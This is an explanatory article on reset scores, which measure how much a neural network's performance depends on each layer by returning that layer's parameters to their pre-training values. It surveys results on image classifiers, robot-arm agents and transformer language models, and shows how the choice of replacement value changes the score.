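# Resetting Parameters to Their Initial Values as a Measure of Their Importance

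## What the measure is and how it is computed

Resetting parameters to their initial values measures how much a part of a trained neural network matters to the network's performance. An experimenter returns one group of parameters to the values they had before training, leaves the rest unchanged, and checks how much worse the network performs. The group's importance score is high if performance drops a lot and near zero if it barely changes. The method requires a copy of the initial values but no further training, and researchers have applied it to image classifiers, reinforcement-learning agents and language models.

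### Parameters, loss and training

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, usually arranged in layers that pass their outputs on to one another. Training adjusts the parameters until the function does something useful. For example, *Softmax Regression Implementation*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, uses a single layer to sort 28-by-28-pixel pictures of clothing into ten classes. This very small network has one weight per pixel for each class, plus one added constant, a bias, for each class. That makes 7,850 parameters, compared with billions in large language models.

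The loss measures how badly the network does on a set of examples, and training lowers it. For classifiers, the loss is usually cross-entropy. The network assigns a probability to every class, and cross-entropy is the negative natural logarithm of the correct class's probability, averaged over the examples. An example's loss is 0.69 if the correct class has probability 0.5, and 2.30 if it has probability 0.1.

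Training usually starts from small random numbers, a practice called random initialisation, because units that started identical would receive identical adjustments and stay identical. The clothing classifier draws its weights from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.01. With weights that small, all ten classes are about equally likely, so the correct one has a probability of about 0.1 and the loss starts near 2.30. After ten passes through the training pictures, the loss on a separate set of pictures is about 0.50.

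During long training runs, programmers save checkpoints, which are complete copies of the parameters at given moments. This method depends on a checkpoint from before the first training step, which is easy to forget to save because the network can't do anything yet.

Fine-tuning starts from a pretrained network, often one trained on a very large and general dataset, and adapts it to a narrower task. The initial values are then the pretrained values rather than random numbers. In both fine-tuning and training from scratch, a parameter's update is its trained value minus its initial value, and a reset removes this update. The reset leaves a random number if the network was trained from scratch, but a working part of a capable model if it was fine-tuned. This difference will be important later.

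Resetting is an unusual kind of ablation. Ablating a component of a system means removing it and seeing how the system performs without it. Machine learning borrowed the term from brain surgery. A reset removes only the changes that training made to the component, which stays in place and continues to compute.

### The reset score

Write θ⁰ for the initial values of all the parameters, θ* for the trained values, and L for the loss on some fixed set of examples. For a group of parameters S, the reset score is

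score(S) = L(θ* with S at its initial values) − L(θ*)

The procedure follows directly.

1. Save all the parameters before the first training step.
2. Train the network in the ordinary way and measure its loss.
3. Choose a group S.
4. Overwrite S with its saved initial values and leave every other parameter at its trained value.
5. Measure the loss again on the same examples, with no further training, and subtract the trained network's loss.

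Scoring another group requires restoring S to its trained values and returning to step 3. Each group takes one pass over the evaluation data and no gradient computation, so scoring each layer of a fifty-layer network separately takes fifty-one evaluations, including one of the trained network with nothing reset.

Step 5's ban on further training is part of the definition. Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019), who introduced the method in *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, evaluate the mixture of trained and untrained weights directly. If the other parameters could adjust after the swap, the experiment would show whether some network can work without training in S. Zhang and colleagues tested that separately by holding chosen layers at their random values throughout training. The reset score instead describes the network that training actually produced, whose other layers developed alongside a trained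 S.

A raw difference in loss is hard to compare between tasks. Dividing by the total gain from training gives the normalised form:

normalised score(S) = score(S) / (L(θ⁰) − L(θ*))

When S contains every parameter, the reset network is the untrained network, and the normalised score is 1. For the clothing classifier, the raw score of the whole network is about 2.30 − 0.50 = 1.80.

The normalised score can fall outside the range 0 to 1. It exceeds 1 when a partly reset network does worse than an untrained one. The untrained classifier spreads its probability over ten classes and has a loss of 2.30 per example. Trained layers that receive unfamiliar inputs can have a much higher loss, because they can put nearly all the probability on a wrong class and cross-entropy has no upper limit. The score is negative when the network does better without the update. The scores of different groups need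 not add up to 1, even if the groups together cover the whole network, so they can't be read as shares.

### A worked example

For example, a classifier with ten classes might have a loss of 2.30 before training, the value for ten equally likely classes, and 0.20 after training. Resetting one layer to its initial values, while keeping the rest at their trained values, might then raise the loss to 0.65.

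The reset score of that layer is 0.65 − 0.20 = 0.45. Training reduced the loss by 2.30 − 0.20 = 2.10, so the normalised score is 0.45 / 2.10, or about 21%. This means that resetting this layer alone undoes about a fifth of the reduction in loss from training.

Suppose the experimenter had recorded accuracy instead of loss. Accuracy is the fraction of examples on which the correct class has the highest score, regardless of the margin. A loss of 0.20 corresponds to a probability of about 0.82 for the correct class, and a loss of 0.65 to about 0.52. If the reset lowered this probability from 0.82 to 0.52 on every example, the correct class would still rank first, because the other nine classes would share only 0.48. Accuracy would be 100% both before and after the reset, so a score computed from it would be zero.

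The same average rise of 0.45 could also come from a few examples. Suppose the reset left ninety examples in a hundred unchanged and raised the loss on each of the other ten by 4.5. The correct class would then have a probability of about 0.01 on those ten, so it couldn't be the top class, and accuracy would drop by ten points. The average loss doesn't distinguish this case from a slight loss of confidence on every example, so it helps to look at the losses of single examples before interpreting it.

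Liao, Bao and Cao (2026) report a real case of the accuracy problem in *Reversion, Retention, and Semantic Intervention*. They fine-tuned CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to recognise patterns in synthetic financial charts, and then reset some of the weights in its attention layers, which combine information from different parts of the image. Accuracy was 98.46% both before and after the reset, but the margin (the score of the correct class minus that of its closest rival) fell from 7.58 to 6.06. Cross-entropy loss showed no clear change either, moving by −0.008 with an uncertainty interval that included zero. Measuring loss instead of accuracy is usually wise, but loss can also be too insensitive to detect the effect of a reset.

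### The choices behind a score

Computing a reset score requires several decisions, and a different decision can change the score or even its sign.

The group can be a single weight, a neuron, an attention head (one of several units that work in parallel inside an attention layer), a layer, a run of neighbouring layers, all the weights of one type, or even half the network. Scoring each weight of a billion-parameter model separately would take a billion evaluations, so most work uses larger groups. Zhang and colleagues reset whole layers or, in residual networks, whole blocks of several layers, which shortcut connections carry a signal around. Chatterji, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2019), in *The intriguing role of module criticality in the generalization of deep networks*, repeated the analysis on a residual network but reset each convolution, the basic operation inside a block, separately. Liao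 and colleagues group by type of weight. When they reset the value and output weights of attention, they also reset the value biases but leave the output bias tuned. The definition of S should specify such details. A large group contains more of the changes made in training than a small one, so a fair comparison needs a matched control, meaning a group of equal size that undergoes the same intervention.

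The score can depend even more on the data than on the group. Ahuja and Blevins (2026), in *Specializing Without Forgetting*, continued training gemma-3-4b, an open language model, on text in 32 languages, then reset windows of six consecutive layers to the base model's values. Resetting the six layers that start at layer 10 (counting from zero) raised accuracy on Belebele, a reading-comprehension test, by 5.9 percentage points. The same reset lowered the result on FLORES, a translation test, by 3.5 points of ChrF, which measures character overlap with a reference translation. For metrics where higher is better, the subtraction is reversed to trained minus reset, so that harm from the reset still counts as positive. These layers therefore have a score of −5.9 on Belebele and +3.5 on FLORES. The negative score means that the update to those layers had damaged reading comprehension. Resetting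 the six layers that start at layer 27, near the end of the network, lowered ChrF by 18.5 points and left comprehension almost unchanged, so calling either window "important" means little without naming the task.

Scores can also differ between training data and held-out data, because the loss on training examples rewards memorisation. The difference may be small in practice. Chatterji and colleagues saw similar patterns in training loss, training error and test error for their residual network. This suggests that the choice of data matters little for image classification when scores are averaged over a whole dataset, but it does not rule out the kind of disagreement Ahuja and Blevins found between two tasks.

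Then there is the value that replaces the trained one. The reset uses the exact numbers from which the run began. Several neighbouring interventions differ in this respect:

- Re-randomisation puts in fresh random numbers from the distribution that initialisation used.
- Rewinding puts the group back to its values at a saved point during training, so that a reset is rewinding to step zero.
- Zeroing sets the parameters to zero.
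- Retention runs the opposite test: it keeps the update of the chosen group and resets everything else.

If the initial checkpoint has been lost, drawing new starting values with another random seed is a re-randomisation, not a reset, and the two can give very different results. Bypassing a layer while leaving its parameters unchanged is also different from a reset. *ADEPT* (2025), a method for adapting language models to new domains, uses a bypass and scores each layer by the same subtraction, loss after the intervention minus loss before. But a bypass removes everything the layer does, including whatever it could do before training, so the score measures something different.

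Finally, the experimenter can reset one group at a time or several together. Single resets take less compute and are easier to describe, but they only measure a group's importance when all the other groups keep their trained values. Zhang and colleagues found that layers that can be reset individually with little effect on performance can't always be reset together.

The terminology in the literature is inconsistent. Zhang and colleagues call the operation re-initialisation, Chatterji and colleagues call it rewinding, and both Liao and colleagues and Ahuja and Blevins call it reversion. Re-initialisation is also the name of a training technique that has nothing to do with scoring importance. *When Does Re-initialization Work?* examines this technique, which re-initialises a network in the middle of training so that it generalises better.

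### Where the measure comes from

Zhang and colleagues were trying to explain why large networks often perform well on new examples. These networks have enough parameters to memorise their training data, even when the labels are random, so by classical statistics they should perform poorly on new examples. One possible explanation is that training uses only part of the available capacity, so that the effective number of parameters is far below the total.

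A layer's random initial values are independent of the training data, so they can't store anything about it. If resetting the layer to those values doesn't hurt the network's performance, its trained values weren't needed to fit the data, and one might leave them out of the parameter count.

Zhang and colleagues make the idea concrete with a simple bound. Suppose a theorem guarantees that error on new data is at most the training error plus a penalty B(m, n), where m is the number of parameters, n is the number of training examples, and the penalty grows with m. If a fraction ρ of the parameters can return to their initial values while the training error rises by at most ε, the guarantee for the reset network becomes

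error on new data ≤ training error + ε + B((1 − ρ)m, n)

For a network of ten million parameters, 40% of them dispensable in this sense, the penalty would be calculated for only six million. But one has to know which layers are dispensable before seeing the training data. Zhang and colleagues answer that the pattern is regular enough to guess from the architecture, and that trying K different guesses adds only a term of order log K. They also concede that bounds based on parameter counts are usually vacuous for deep networks, because the error rates they allow are too high to be informative. The argument is more useful for showing why the measurement bears on complexity than as a guarantee.

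They measured the classification error on test images after the swap. They called layers "critical" if resetting them badly harms performance and "ambient" if resetting them barely changes it, and noted that no universal threshold separates the two. In the journal version, Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2022) replaced "ambient" with "robust", which has become the more common term. They concluded that counting parameters or measuring the size of the weights is too coarse a way to study how deep networks generalise.

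Within the year, *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (2019) presented the technique as a measure of how important a layer's parameters are to task performance, and used it to compare agents with similar networks but tasks of different difficulty. Recent work on fine-tuned models goes further from the original purpose. Ahuja and Blevins use resets to decide which layers to protect during training, and Liao and colleagues use them to study what particular updates contribute to a learned skill. Both uses are legitimate, but Zhang and colleagues built the test to find spare capacity in a whole network, using an average over all test images, so its results don't automatically explain how the network produces any single behaviour.

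### Two readings of a high score

A reset score of 0.45 for a layer can be read as supporting two similar claims. The weaker claim is that training the layer mattered, given the rest of the trained network. This means that when all other parameters keep their trained values, the network has a lower loss with the layer's trained values than with its initial ones. The experiment establishes this for the chosen data and metric.

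The stronger claim is that this group performs the function, such as recognising or translating. A group can score high without doing so. For example, one layer might detect wheels while the layer before it only passes the image along, in a form the detector came to depend on during training. Resetting the earlier layer gives the detector inputs it can't use, so the loss jumps and the earlier layer scores high, even though the later layer detects the wheels.

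A low score is just as ambiguous. Zhang and colleagues suggest that in wide networks many upper layers act as random projections, which scramble their input but happen to preserve what the classifier needs. Such a layer is necessary, but its reset score is near zero because its initial values already work and training added little. In other cases the update did add something, but updates elsewhere in the network support the same predictions, so removing one of them barely lowers accuracy. Liao and colleagues warn specifically against inferring "no functional contribution" from a small drop in accuracy.

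## What resetting single layers has shown

In most of the networks researchers have tested, resetting a single layer to its initial values lowers accuracy a lot for a few layers and only a little for many others. The positions of the few critical layers vary with the architecture, the difficulty of the task and the training method.

### Fully connected networks on MNIST

Zhang and colleagues tested three families of image classifier. The simplest were fully connected networks, in which every unit of a layer receives every output of the previous layer. VGG networks have many convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the picture, followed by a few fully connected layers. Residual networks, or ResNets, had up to 152 layers. The training data came from MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small colour pictures in ten classes) and ImageNet (over a million photographs in a thousand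 classes).

In their main runs, Zhang and colleagues trained networks without two standard techniques: batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's outputs to a standard mean and spread, and weight decay, which keeps pulling weights towards zero. Both can change a layer's weights for reasons that have little to do with what the layer needs to learn, so omitting them was meant to give a cleaner measurement. It also made the networks less accurate, raising a 50-layer ResNet's error rate on ImageNet test pictures from 25.0% to 34.8%.

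On MNIST, only the first layer was critical in networks with enough units per layer. Resetting any layer above it to its random starting values did little harm. In narrower networks, the upper layers depended more on their training updates.

Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist (2026), in *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work*, repeated this experiment on a larger scale. They trained 100 copies of a network with five hidden layers of 512 units and an output layer, each copy from a different random start, and reset every layer separately. The trained networks classified 96.8% of test digits correctly. These are the average changes after a reset:

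| Layer reset | Fall in accuracy (points) | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39.9 | 1.226 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 0.285 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 0.297 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 0.317 |
| 5 | 1.7 | 0.364 |
| 6 (output) | 7.0 | 0.522 |

The first layer stands out. Training can't have lowered the loss by more than its starting value of about 2.30, so resetting the first layer alone undoes over half of that reduction.

Mason-Williams and colleagues call the other five layers robust. They are robust compared with the first layer, but resetting any of them still increases the error rate substantially. Resetting the output layer raises it from about 3% to about 10%. Even resetting layer 4, which reduces accuracy the least, increases the number of errors by nearly half.

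The layers also rank differently by accuracy than by loss, so which one is least important depends on the metric. Layer 2 has the lowest score by loss but the third highest by accuracy. After layer 3, 4 or 5 is reset, the network still gives the same answer on about 96% of the test images, so much of the rise in loss probably comes from lower confidence in answers that don't change. Resetting layer 2 changes more answers, about 8%, but raises the loss slightly less.

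With 100 copies, we can also estimate how much a reset score varies between training runs. The average fall for the first layer has a standard error of 0.94 points, which for 100 networks implies a standard deviation of about 9 points. Falls of 30 and 50 points are therefore both ordinary for the same layer, architecture and dataset. For layer 2 the standard deviation is about 3 points, half that layer's average fall. A single trained network would still show the broad pattern, but it might not show the same exact ranking of the middle layers.

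### Deeper networks and harder tasks

In VGG networks on CIFAR-10, there were several critical layers, again near the input, and the upper layers were robust. In ResNets, by contrast, the critical blocks were spread across the network's stages, each of which contains several blocks and works on a smaller, more abstract version of the picture than the stage before. The first block of a stage was typically more sensitive than the later ones. It usually has to convert the signal to the new stage's format, whereas later blocks only adjust a signal that the shortcut connection would carry forward anyway.

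The 2019 version of the paper by Zhang and colleagues reports these average test errors when one block at a time is reset:

| Network and task | Error, fully trained (%) | Average error, one block reset (%) | Rise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101, CIFAR-10 | 8.53 | 8.87 | 0.34 |
| ResNet-152, CIFAR-10 | 8.54 | 8.74 | 0.20 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 34.74 | 38.54 | 3.80 |
| ResNet-101, ImageNet | 32.78 | 33.84 | 1.06 |
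| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 31.74 | 32.42 | 0.68 |

The same architecture is about three times as sensitive to resetting on ImageNet, the harder task, as on CIFAR-10. The average rise in error goes from 0.34 to 1.06 points for ResNet-101 and from 0.20 to 0.68 for ResNet-152. Deeper networks are less sensitive, with the average rise on ImageNet falling from 3.80 points with 50 layers to 0.68 with 152. This fits the idea of spare capacity that motivated the experiment, but part of the effect arises because a deeper network has more blocks, so each one is a smaller fraction of the whole.

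Individual blocks differ widely from these averages. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the average rise in error is 3.80 points, with a spread of 5.36 points around it. Resets seldom reduce the error, so resetting most blocks must raise it by less than 3.80 points, and resetting a few must raise it by much more.

How much a layer changes during training only partly explains whether it is robust to resetting, so measuring that change is a poor substitute for running the reset. A layer that has barely changed should lose little when it is reset, and Zhang and colleagues write in the journal version that robust layers often hardly change during training. In a 16-layer VGG network, the robust upper layers had moved a smaller average distance from their starting values, but the largest change to any single weight in those layers was big. In the MNIST networks, there was no obvious relation between the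 distance a layer had moved and the harm from resetting it. For ResNet-50 the relation was weak, and it became unclear once training included batch normalisation and weight decay.

Statistics of the trained weights predict the effect of a reset no better. Mason-Williams and colleagues examined a popular one, alpha, which describes how the eigenvalues of a layer's weight matrix are distributed. Its proponents use it to tell well-trained layers from poorly trained ones. In the MNIST networks, alpha averaged between 3.8 and 4.8 for every trained layer, well inside the range of 2 to 6 that supposedly marks good training, but resetting those layers lowered accuracy by 1.4 to 39.9 points.

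### Networks trained the ordinary way

Zhang and colleagues repeated the resets on ResNet-50 trained with batch normalisation and weight decay, which practitioners nearly always use. They still found a pronounced difference between critical and robust layers on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

Results for a standard published ResNet-50 look much worse than the average 3.80-point rise in error in the table above. In *SR-init*, Tang, Lu and Xuan (2023) took a pretrained ImageNet model with 76.01% accuracy and replaced the parameters in one block at a time with fresh random values. Replacing the least sensitive block lowered accuracy by 26.25 points, and replacing the most sensitive lowered it by 75.59 points, to 0.42%.

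The two experiments differ in their training recipes and replacement values. Tang and colleagues used re-randomisation because the initial values of published models are rarely available. The replacement values are more likely than the recipe alone to explain the different results, because Zhang and colleagues still found robust layers after adding batch normalisation and weight decay. Either way, the low ResNet averages don't justify the belief that most blocks of an off-the-shelf image classifier can be re-randomised without losing accuracy.

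Tang and colleagues wanted to find layers to delete. The least sensitive blocks were mostly near the end of the network. After they removed low-scoring layers and trained the rest further, the model had 39% fewer parameters and an accuracy of 75.41%, 0.6 points below the original. So replacing a block's parameters with random values can lower accuracy by 26 points or more, even when the model can do nearly as well without that block once the other layers are trained further.

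### One architecture, fifty training methods

Comparisons between ResNets and VGG networks invite the conclusion that architecture determines which layers matter. Gavrikov, Agnihotri and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Training Methods Influence the Utilization of Vision Models?*, tested this by holding the architecture fixed. They collected fifty ResNet-50 models, all trained on ImageNet but by different methods:

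- one baseline with the original recipe
- fifteen models from an adversarial-training series, where training pictures contain small changes designed to fool the network
- eighteen with various kinds of augmentation, which alters training pictures in other ways
- six with self-supervised learning, where most of the training uses no class labels
- ten with modern recipes that combine many small improvements

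They then re-randomised one layer at a time, using each model's own initialisation distribution. They treated every convolution separately, whereas Zhang and colleagues replaced whole blocks. The batch-normalisation parameters kept their trained values so that signals would still pass through the network at a reasonable scale.

Their score, called criticality, measures how much the replacement changes the network's class probabilities, rather than its accuracy or loss. For each of 10,000 test pictures, it takes the cosine distance between the lists of probabilities before and after the replacement, which is 0 when the two lists are identical and 1 when they have no class in common. The layer's criticality is the average over all pictures, expressed as a percentage. The measure needs no labels, and it registers a change from one wrong answer to another, which accuracy ignores. However, it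 can't distinguish harm from improvement, and it is rather insensitive to lost confidence. In the earlier worked example, where a reset raised the loss by 0.45, the cosine distance is only about 2.5% if the nine wrong classes are equally likely.

No layer was robust in all fifty models. One convolution late in the third stage had an average criticality of 36%, but the same layer reached 95% in a model trained with PixMix, an augmentation method that blends fractals and similar patterns into the training images. The PixMix models had the highest average criticality in the collection and no robust layers.

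Some layers were critical regardless of training, including the network's first convolution, the final classification layer, and the convolution on the shortcut path at the start of the first stage. The first convolution of each later stage was usually critical too, with more exceptions at greater depth. This agrees with what Zhang and colleagues found at the start of ResNet stages, so architecture determines part of the pattern.

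Otherwise, criticality depended on the training method. Adversarial training raised average criticality, and stronger attacks during training raised it more. Most of the increase was in the first two stages, while the last stage changed little or became slightly less critical. Most self-supervised models had many robust layers in the last three stages and somewhat more critical early layers, but SimCLRv2 had no robust layers. Modern training recipes also made the early blocks more critical and the deeper ones less so. Ordinary augmentations had weaker effects but consistently raised the criticality of some of the deepest layers.

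A statement such as "the late blocks of a ResNet-50 are dispensable" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the training method. This also weakens the proposal by Zhang and colleagues to guess the dispensable layers from the architecture. The proposal could still work if the guess also uses the training method, which an experimenter knows in advance too, but the regularities behind the proposal came from a few fairly simple training recipes.

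This is only indirect evidence against the earlier work, because Gavrikov and colleagues used fresh random values instead of the initial ones. A layer that is critical under re-randomisation may still be robust to a reset. In the MNIST networks of Mason-Williams and colleagues, re-randomising any layer reduced accuracy to about chance. Across the fifty models, the training method changed which layers tolerated random weights. It very probably also changes which layers tolerate their own initial weights, but nobody can check this without the initial checkpoints.

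The result of resetting a layer to random values can depend on which values are drawn. Gavrikov and colleagues averaged the results of three draws for each layer because a few layers in particular models varied greatly between draws. They report a standard error of up to 45%. Three numbers between 0 and 100% can't have a standard error above 33%, so this is probably a standard deviation. In that case, the highest and lowest of the three results differed by at least 78 percentage points, enough for the same layer of the same trained network to look robust after one draw and critical after another.

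This variation differs from that between the 100 MNIST networks, each of which had its own training run. Here the trained network stays the same and only the replacement values change. A true reset doesn't have this noise, because each network has exactly one set of initial values. But if those values happen to be unusually good or bad substitutes, they will skew the score, and there are no other initial values to average over.

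### Agents that control a robot arm

Researchers have also used resets to study networks that learn by trial and error. *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* examines agents that move one of two simulated robot arms, Fetch or Jaco, towards a target they see through a camera. Some agents also received the positions and speeds of the arm's joints, while others had to work out the arm's position from the picture. Half of the agents were trained with domain randomisation, which varies the colours and textures of the simulated scene to help them cope better with the real world.

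All the agents had the same small architecture, with two convolutional layers, a fully connected layer, a recurrent layer that carries information from one moment to the next, and an output layer that chooses the action. The measure of performance was the share of a fixed set of targets that an agent reached, rather than its loss. The set had 80 targets for Fetch and 250 for the harder Jaco task.

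The results mostly resembled those for image classifiers. Rewinding the later layers to their values after a few epochs of training did little harm, even though their weights had kept changing after that point. In the Fetch agents, even resetting the output layer to its initial values did little harm. Agents trained with domain randomisation tolerated rewinding to early and intermediate checkpoints less well, which suggests that they kept learning useful things for longer. The Jaco agent with domain randomisation and no information about its joints learned most slowly. It arguably had the hardest task, since it had to find both the arm and the target in a scene whose appearance kept changing.

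In nearly all agents, the recurrent layer was also fairly robust to a full reset. The agents may still have used memory, since a separate analysis in the same study indicates that agents trained with domain randomisation rely more heavily on recurrent processing than the others do. Random recurrent connections can carry information forward in time, which would explain why resetting the layer had little effect. The study covers only two simulated arms and one small architecture, with five training runs per condition, so it is more an illustration than a general result about reinforcement learning.

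### Transformers

Most language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of similar blocks. Each block has an attention part, which gathers information from other positions in the text, and a small fully connected network, usually called an MLP, which processes each position separately. Both parts have input and output weight matrices.

Mason-Williams and colleagues could truly reset the weights of Pythia-1B, a billion-parameter language model, because its developers published their initial values. They reset one weight matrix at a time and measured how often the model's top guess for the next token (a word or piece of a word) was correct on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They had no initial values for GPT-2, GPT-2 Large and a vision transformer (ViT) that classifies ImageNet pictures, so they re-randomised the weights instead, with ten draws per matrix. The table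 gives the accuracy in per cent, averaged over all matrices of each type.

| Matrix replaced | Pythia-1B (reset) | GPT-2 (re-randomised) | GPT-2 Large (re-randomised) | ViT (re-randomised) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7 | 39.1 | 43.9 | 79.1 |
| Attention input | 42.2 | 36.5 | 43.6 | 77.8 |
| Attention output | 42.7 | 35.4 | 43.0 | 77.5 |
| MLP input | 33.3 | 34.9 | 41.8 | 52.8 |
| MLP output | 41.1 | 35.4 | 42.4 | 71.8 |

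In all four models, the MLP's input matrix is the most sensitive type of matrix. The difference is small in the GPT-2 models and very large in the vision transformer, where replacing an attention matrix lowers performance by less than two points on average and replacing an MLP input matrix lowers it by 26.

Mason-Williams and colleagues describe Pythia's accuracy as typically preserved after a reset. That overstates the result for the MLP input matrices, where average accuracy falls by 14 points from 47.7. The effect also varies widely between blocks. The reported standard error implies a standard deviation of about 12 points across Pythia-1B's sixteen blocks, so some MLP input matrices must be nearly harmless to reset, while resetting others must ruin the model's predictions.

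Each replacement does less damage to GPT-2 Large, which has 36 blocks, than to the 12-block GPT-2, just as deeper ResNets were damaged less than shallower ones. The comparison with Pythia is less certain because the type of replacement differs. But when Mason-Williams and colleagues also re-randomised Pythia, the averages stayed within about one point of those after a reset, unlike in the MNIST networks.

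The components that handle raw input are as critical in these models as the first layer is in an image classifier. Re-randomising GPT-2's table of word positions lowers its score from 39.1% to 7.3%. In the vision transformer, replacing either the layer that converts image patches into the model's internal format or the final classification layer reduces accuracy to 0.1%, which is chance for a thousand classes.

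The journal version of the study by Zhang and colleagues also extends their tests to transformers for images and language. Still, direct evidence from resets comes mostly from image networks, and Pythia-1B is small compared with current language models. Most experiments on larger language models remove layers instead. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024), for example, deletes single layers or swaps neighbouring ones in several families of language model. The models keep 72–95% of their original prediction accuracy, and the first and last layers matter most. Removal is a rough guide to a reset in these models, because the shortcut connections carry the signal past a missing block much as they do past an untrained one. But an untrained block also adds random values to the signal, which the remaining blocks must then process.

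Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, removed layers from base language models and from versions trained further by instruction tuning, reinforcement learning or distillation. Mathematical reasoning depended on a few critical layers, which stayed the same after every kind of further training. This seems to conflict with the findings on the fifty ResNets, probably because all the versions Nepal and colleagues compared started from the same pretrained model, whereas many of the ResNets learned their features separately, under different methods from the beginning. Together, the two studies suggest that the training that first builds a network's abilities largely decides which layers are critical, and that later training tends to keep the same layers critical.

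## How the replacement value changes the score

The reset score compares a group's trained values with its initial ones. An experimenter could put other numbers in the group instead, and only the replacement r in the formula would change:

score(S, r) = L(θ* with S set to r) − L(θ*)

The choice of r determines what the network loses.

| Replacement | What the network loses |
|---|---|
| Initial values | Everything training changed in the group |
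| Values from an earlier checkpoint | The changes made after that checkpoint |
| Fresh random values | The changes made in training, and the particular numbers training started from |
| Zero | Everything the group does, whether or not training put it there |

Subtracting the reset score from the re-randomisation score cancels out the trained network's loss, leaving the loss with fresh random numbers in S minus the loss with the original random numbers there. This difference is the effect on the loss of exchanging one random draw for another.

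### Parameters that did not move

If a parameter ends training at exactly its initial value, resetting it changes nothing, so its reset score is zero, no matter how much the network relies on it.

In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) trained a mask instead of the weights. The mask either keeps each weight at its random initial value or sets it to zero. A fully connected network made this way classified 95.3% of MNIST digits correctly, compared with 97.7% for the same network with ordinary training.

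Every weight that the masked network uses still has its initial value, so resetting all of them together gives a score of zero. Setting the same weights to zero instead would leave the network with no working connections and an accuracy of about 10%. Resetting the weights that the mask removed restores the original random network and undoes the whole gain, so their normalised score is 1. The reset score therefore gives all the importance to weights the masked network doesn't use. This correctly describes where the changes were, but it would be a bad guide to which weights produce the network's accuracy.

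Fine-tuned language models also contain many parameters with a score of exactly zero, partly because of how computers store numbers. A common 16-bit format, bf16, keeps only two or three significant digits, so a small change to a large weight can disappear in rounding. *What a Weight Update Buys* (Shiromani, 2026) examined a released version of OLMo-2-1B, a billion-parameter model, after direct preference optimisation (DPO), a training stage that uses pairs of better and worse answers. In that version, 47.9% of the weights were identical to their values before DPO. When Shiromani repeated the training with 32-bit weights and then rounded the result to bf16, almost exactly the same share was identical. Most of these weights had presumably changed during training, but by too little to make a difference after rounding.

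The effect is larger if training itself updates 16-bit weights without keeping a more precise copy. The usual optimiser changes each weight by about the learning rate at every step, and rounding cancels the change if the weight is more than roughly 256 to 512 times larger than the change. At a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, this froze 90–91% of the weights in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters. The frozen weights are the larger ones, which the pretrained model may well depend on heavily, but the number format makes their reset scores zero regardless of their importance.

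A parameter that moved only slightly can still have a large score. Shiromani measured how much updates from several training stages shift a model's predicted probabilities, compared with random changes of the same size. Two long stretches of pretraining moved the weights by more than a third of their overall size, but shifted the predictions no more than random changes would. DPO updates in several larger models were hundreds of times smaller, yet had 378 to 22,570 times the effect of random changes of their own size. These ratios come from an approximation for small changes, so they aren't reset scores, but they suggest that the distance a group of parameters has moved is a poor guide to its score in language models too.

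### Dependence on one random draw

In the MNIST networks of Zhang and colleagues, the layers above the first could be reset to their initial values without much loss of accuracy, but re-randomising them reduced accuracy to chance. The new random values came from the same distribution as the initial ones, so the rest of the network must have depended on the specific initial values.

The effect of the replacement value is easiest to see in the output layer. At initialisation, random weights connect its 256 input features to ten classes, so a given feature might favour "7" and count against "2". Training then adjusts the layers below so that pictures of sevens activate features that favour "7". If the output layer barely needs to change, its initial values will still work after training. A new random draw connects the same features to the classes differently, so the lower layers no longer match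 the output layer.

Re-randomisation is also a bigger change. Two independent random vectors with many entries are almost perpendicular, so if they have the same norm (the square root of the sum of their squared entries), the distance between them is about √2 times that norm. Re-randomising a layer whose weights didn't change during training therefore moves it by about 1.4 times its norm, while zeroing it moves it by exactly its norm and resetting it doesn't move it at all.

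In the 100 MNIST networks of Mason-Williams and colleagues, resetting the fourth layer lowered accuracy by 1.4 points, whereas re-randomising it lowered accuracy by about 87. About 85 of those points come from losing the layer's original random values. Someone who had only the re-randomisation result would conclude that training this layer was essential, when it contributed very little.

In ResNets, the two replacements give much more similar results. Zhang and colleagues found that residual blocks that were robust to a reset were also robust to re-randomisation, while the final classification layer was robust only to a reset. They suggest that the signal on the shortcut connection dominates what the block adds to it, so the block's exact random values matter less. The same explanation would fit Pythia-1B, which has shortcuts around every block and whose average accuracy was nearly the same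 after a reset as after re-randomisation. If the initial checkpoint is unavailable, fresh random values are therefore a more reasonable substitute in networks with shortcuts than in plain ones, though they are safest for blocks inside the network and risky for the output layer.

A particular set of initial weights may matter largely because of its signs. Zhou and colleagues studied pruned networks, from which they had permanently removed many weights. Such networks train well from their original initial values but poorly from new ones. They trained well again when each new value had the same sign as the old one, even if all the weights in a layer had the same size. But these networks could adapt through further training, whereas a reset score is measured without any, so matching signs might not be enough to preserve a trained network's performance.

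### Untrained layers compared with missing layers

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a network could do without its robust layers by training ResNets in two reduced forms. In one, all the residual blocks except the first in each stage stayed frozen at their random initial values. In the other, the same blocks were left out. The table gives the error rates on test images in per cent.

| Network and task | All blocks trained | Blocks frozen | Blocks removed |
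|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 8.40 | 11.74 | 9.23 |
| ResNet-101, CIFAR-10 | 8.53 | 9.21 | 9.23 |
| ResNet-152, CIFAR-10 | 8.54 | 9.17 | 9.23 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 34.74 | 44.36 | 41.50 |
| ResNet-101, ImageNet | 32.78 | 36.03 | 41.50 |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 31.74 | 35.75 | 41.50 |

The last column has a single value per task because the three networks differ only in the number of later blocks, and removing those blocks leaves the same small network.

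On ImageNet, ResNet-101 and ResNet-152 do 5 to 6 points better with blocks frozen at their random initial values than without those blocks, so the frozen blocks must contribute something. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the random projections that the blocks perform. Yet the reset score of each frozen block is exactly zero, because its values never changed.

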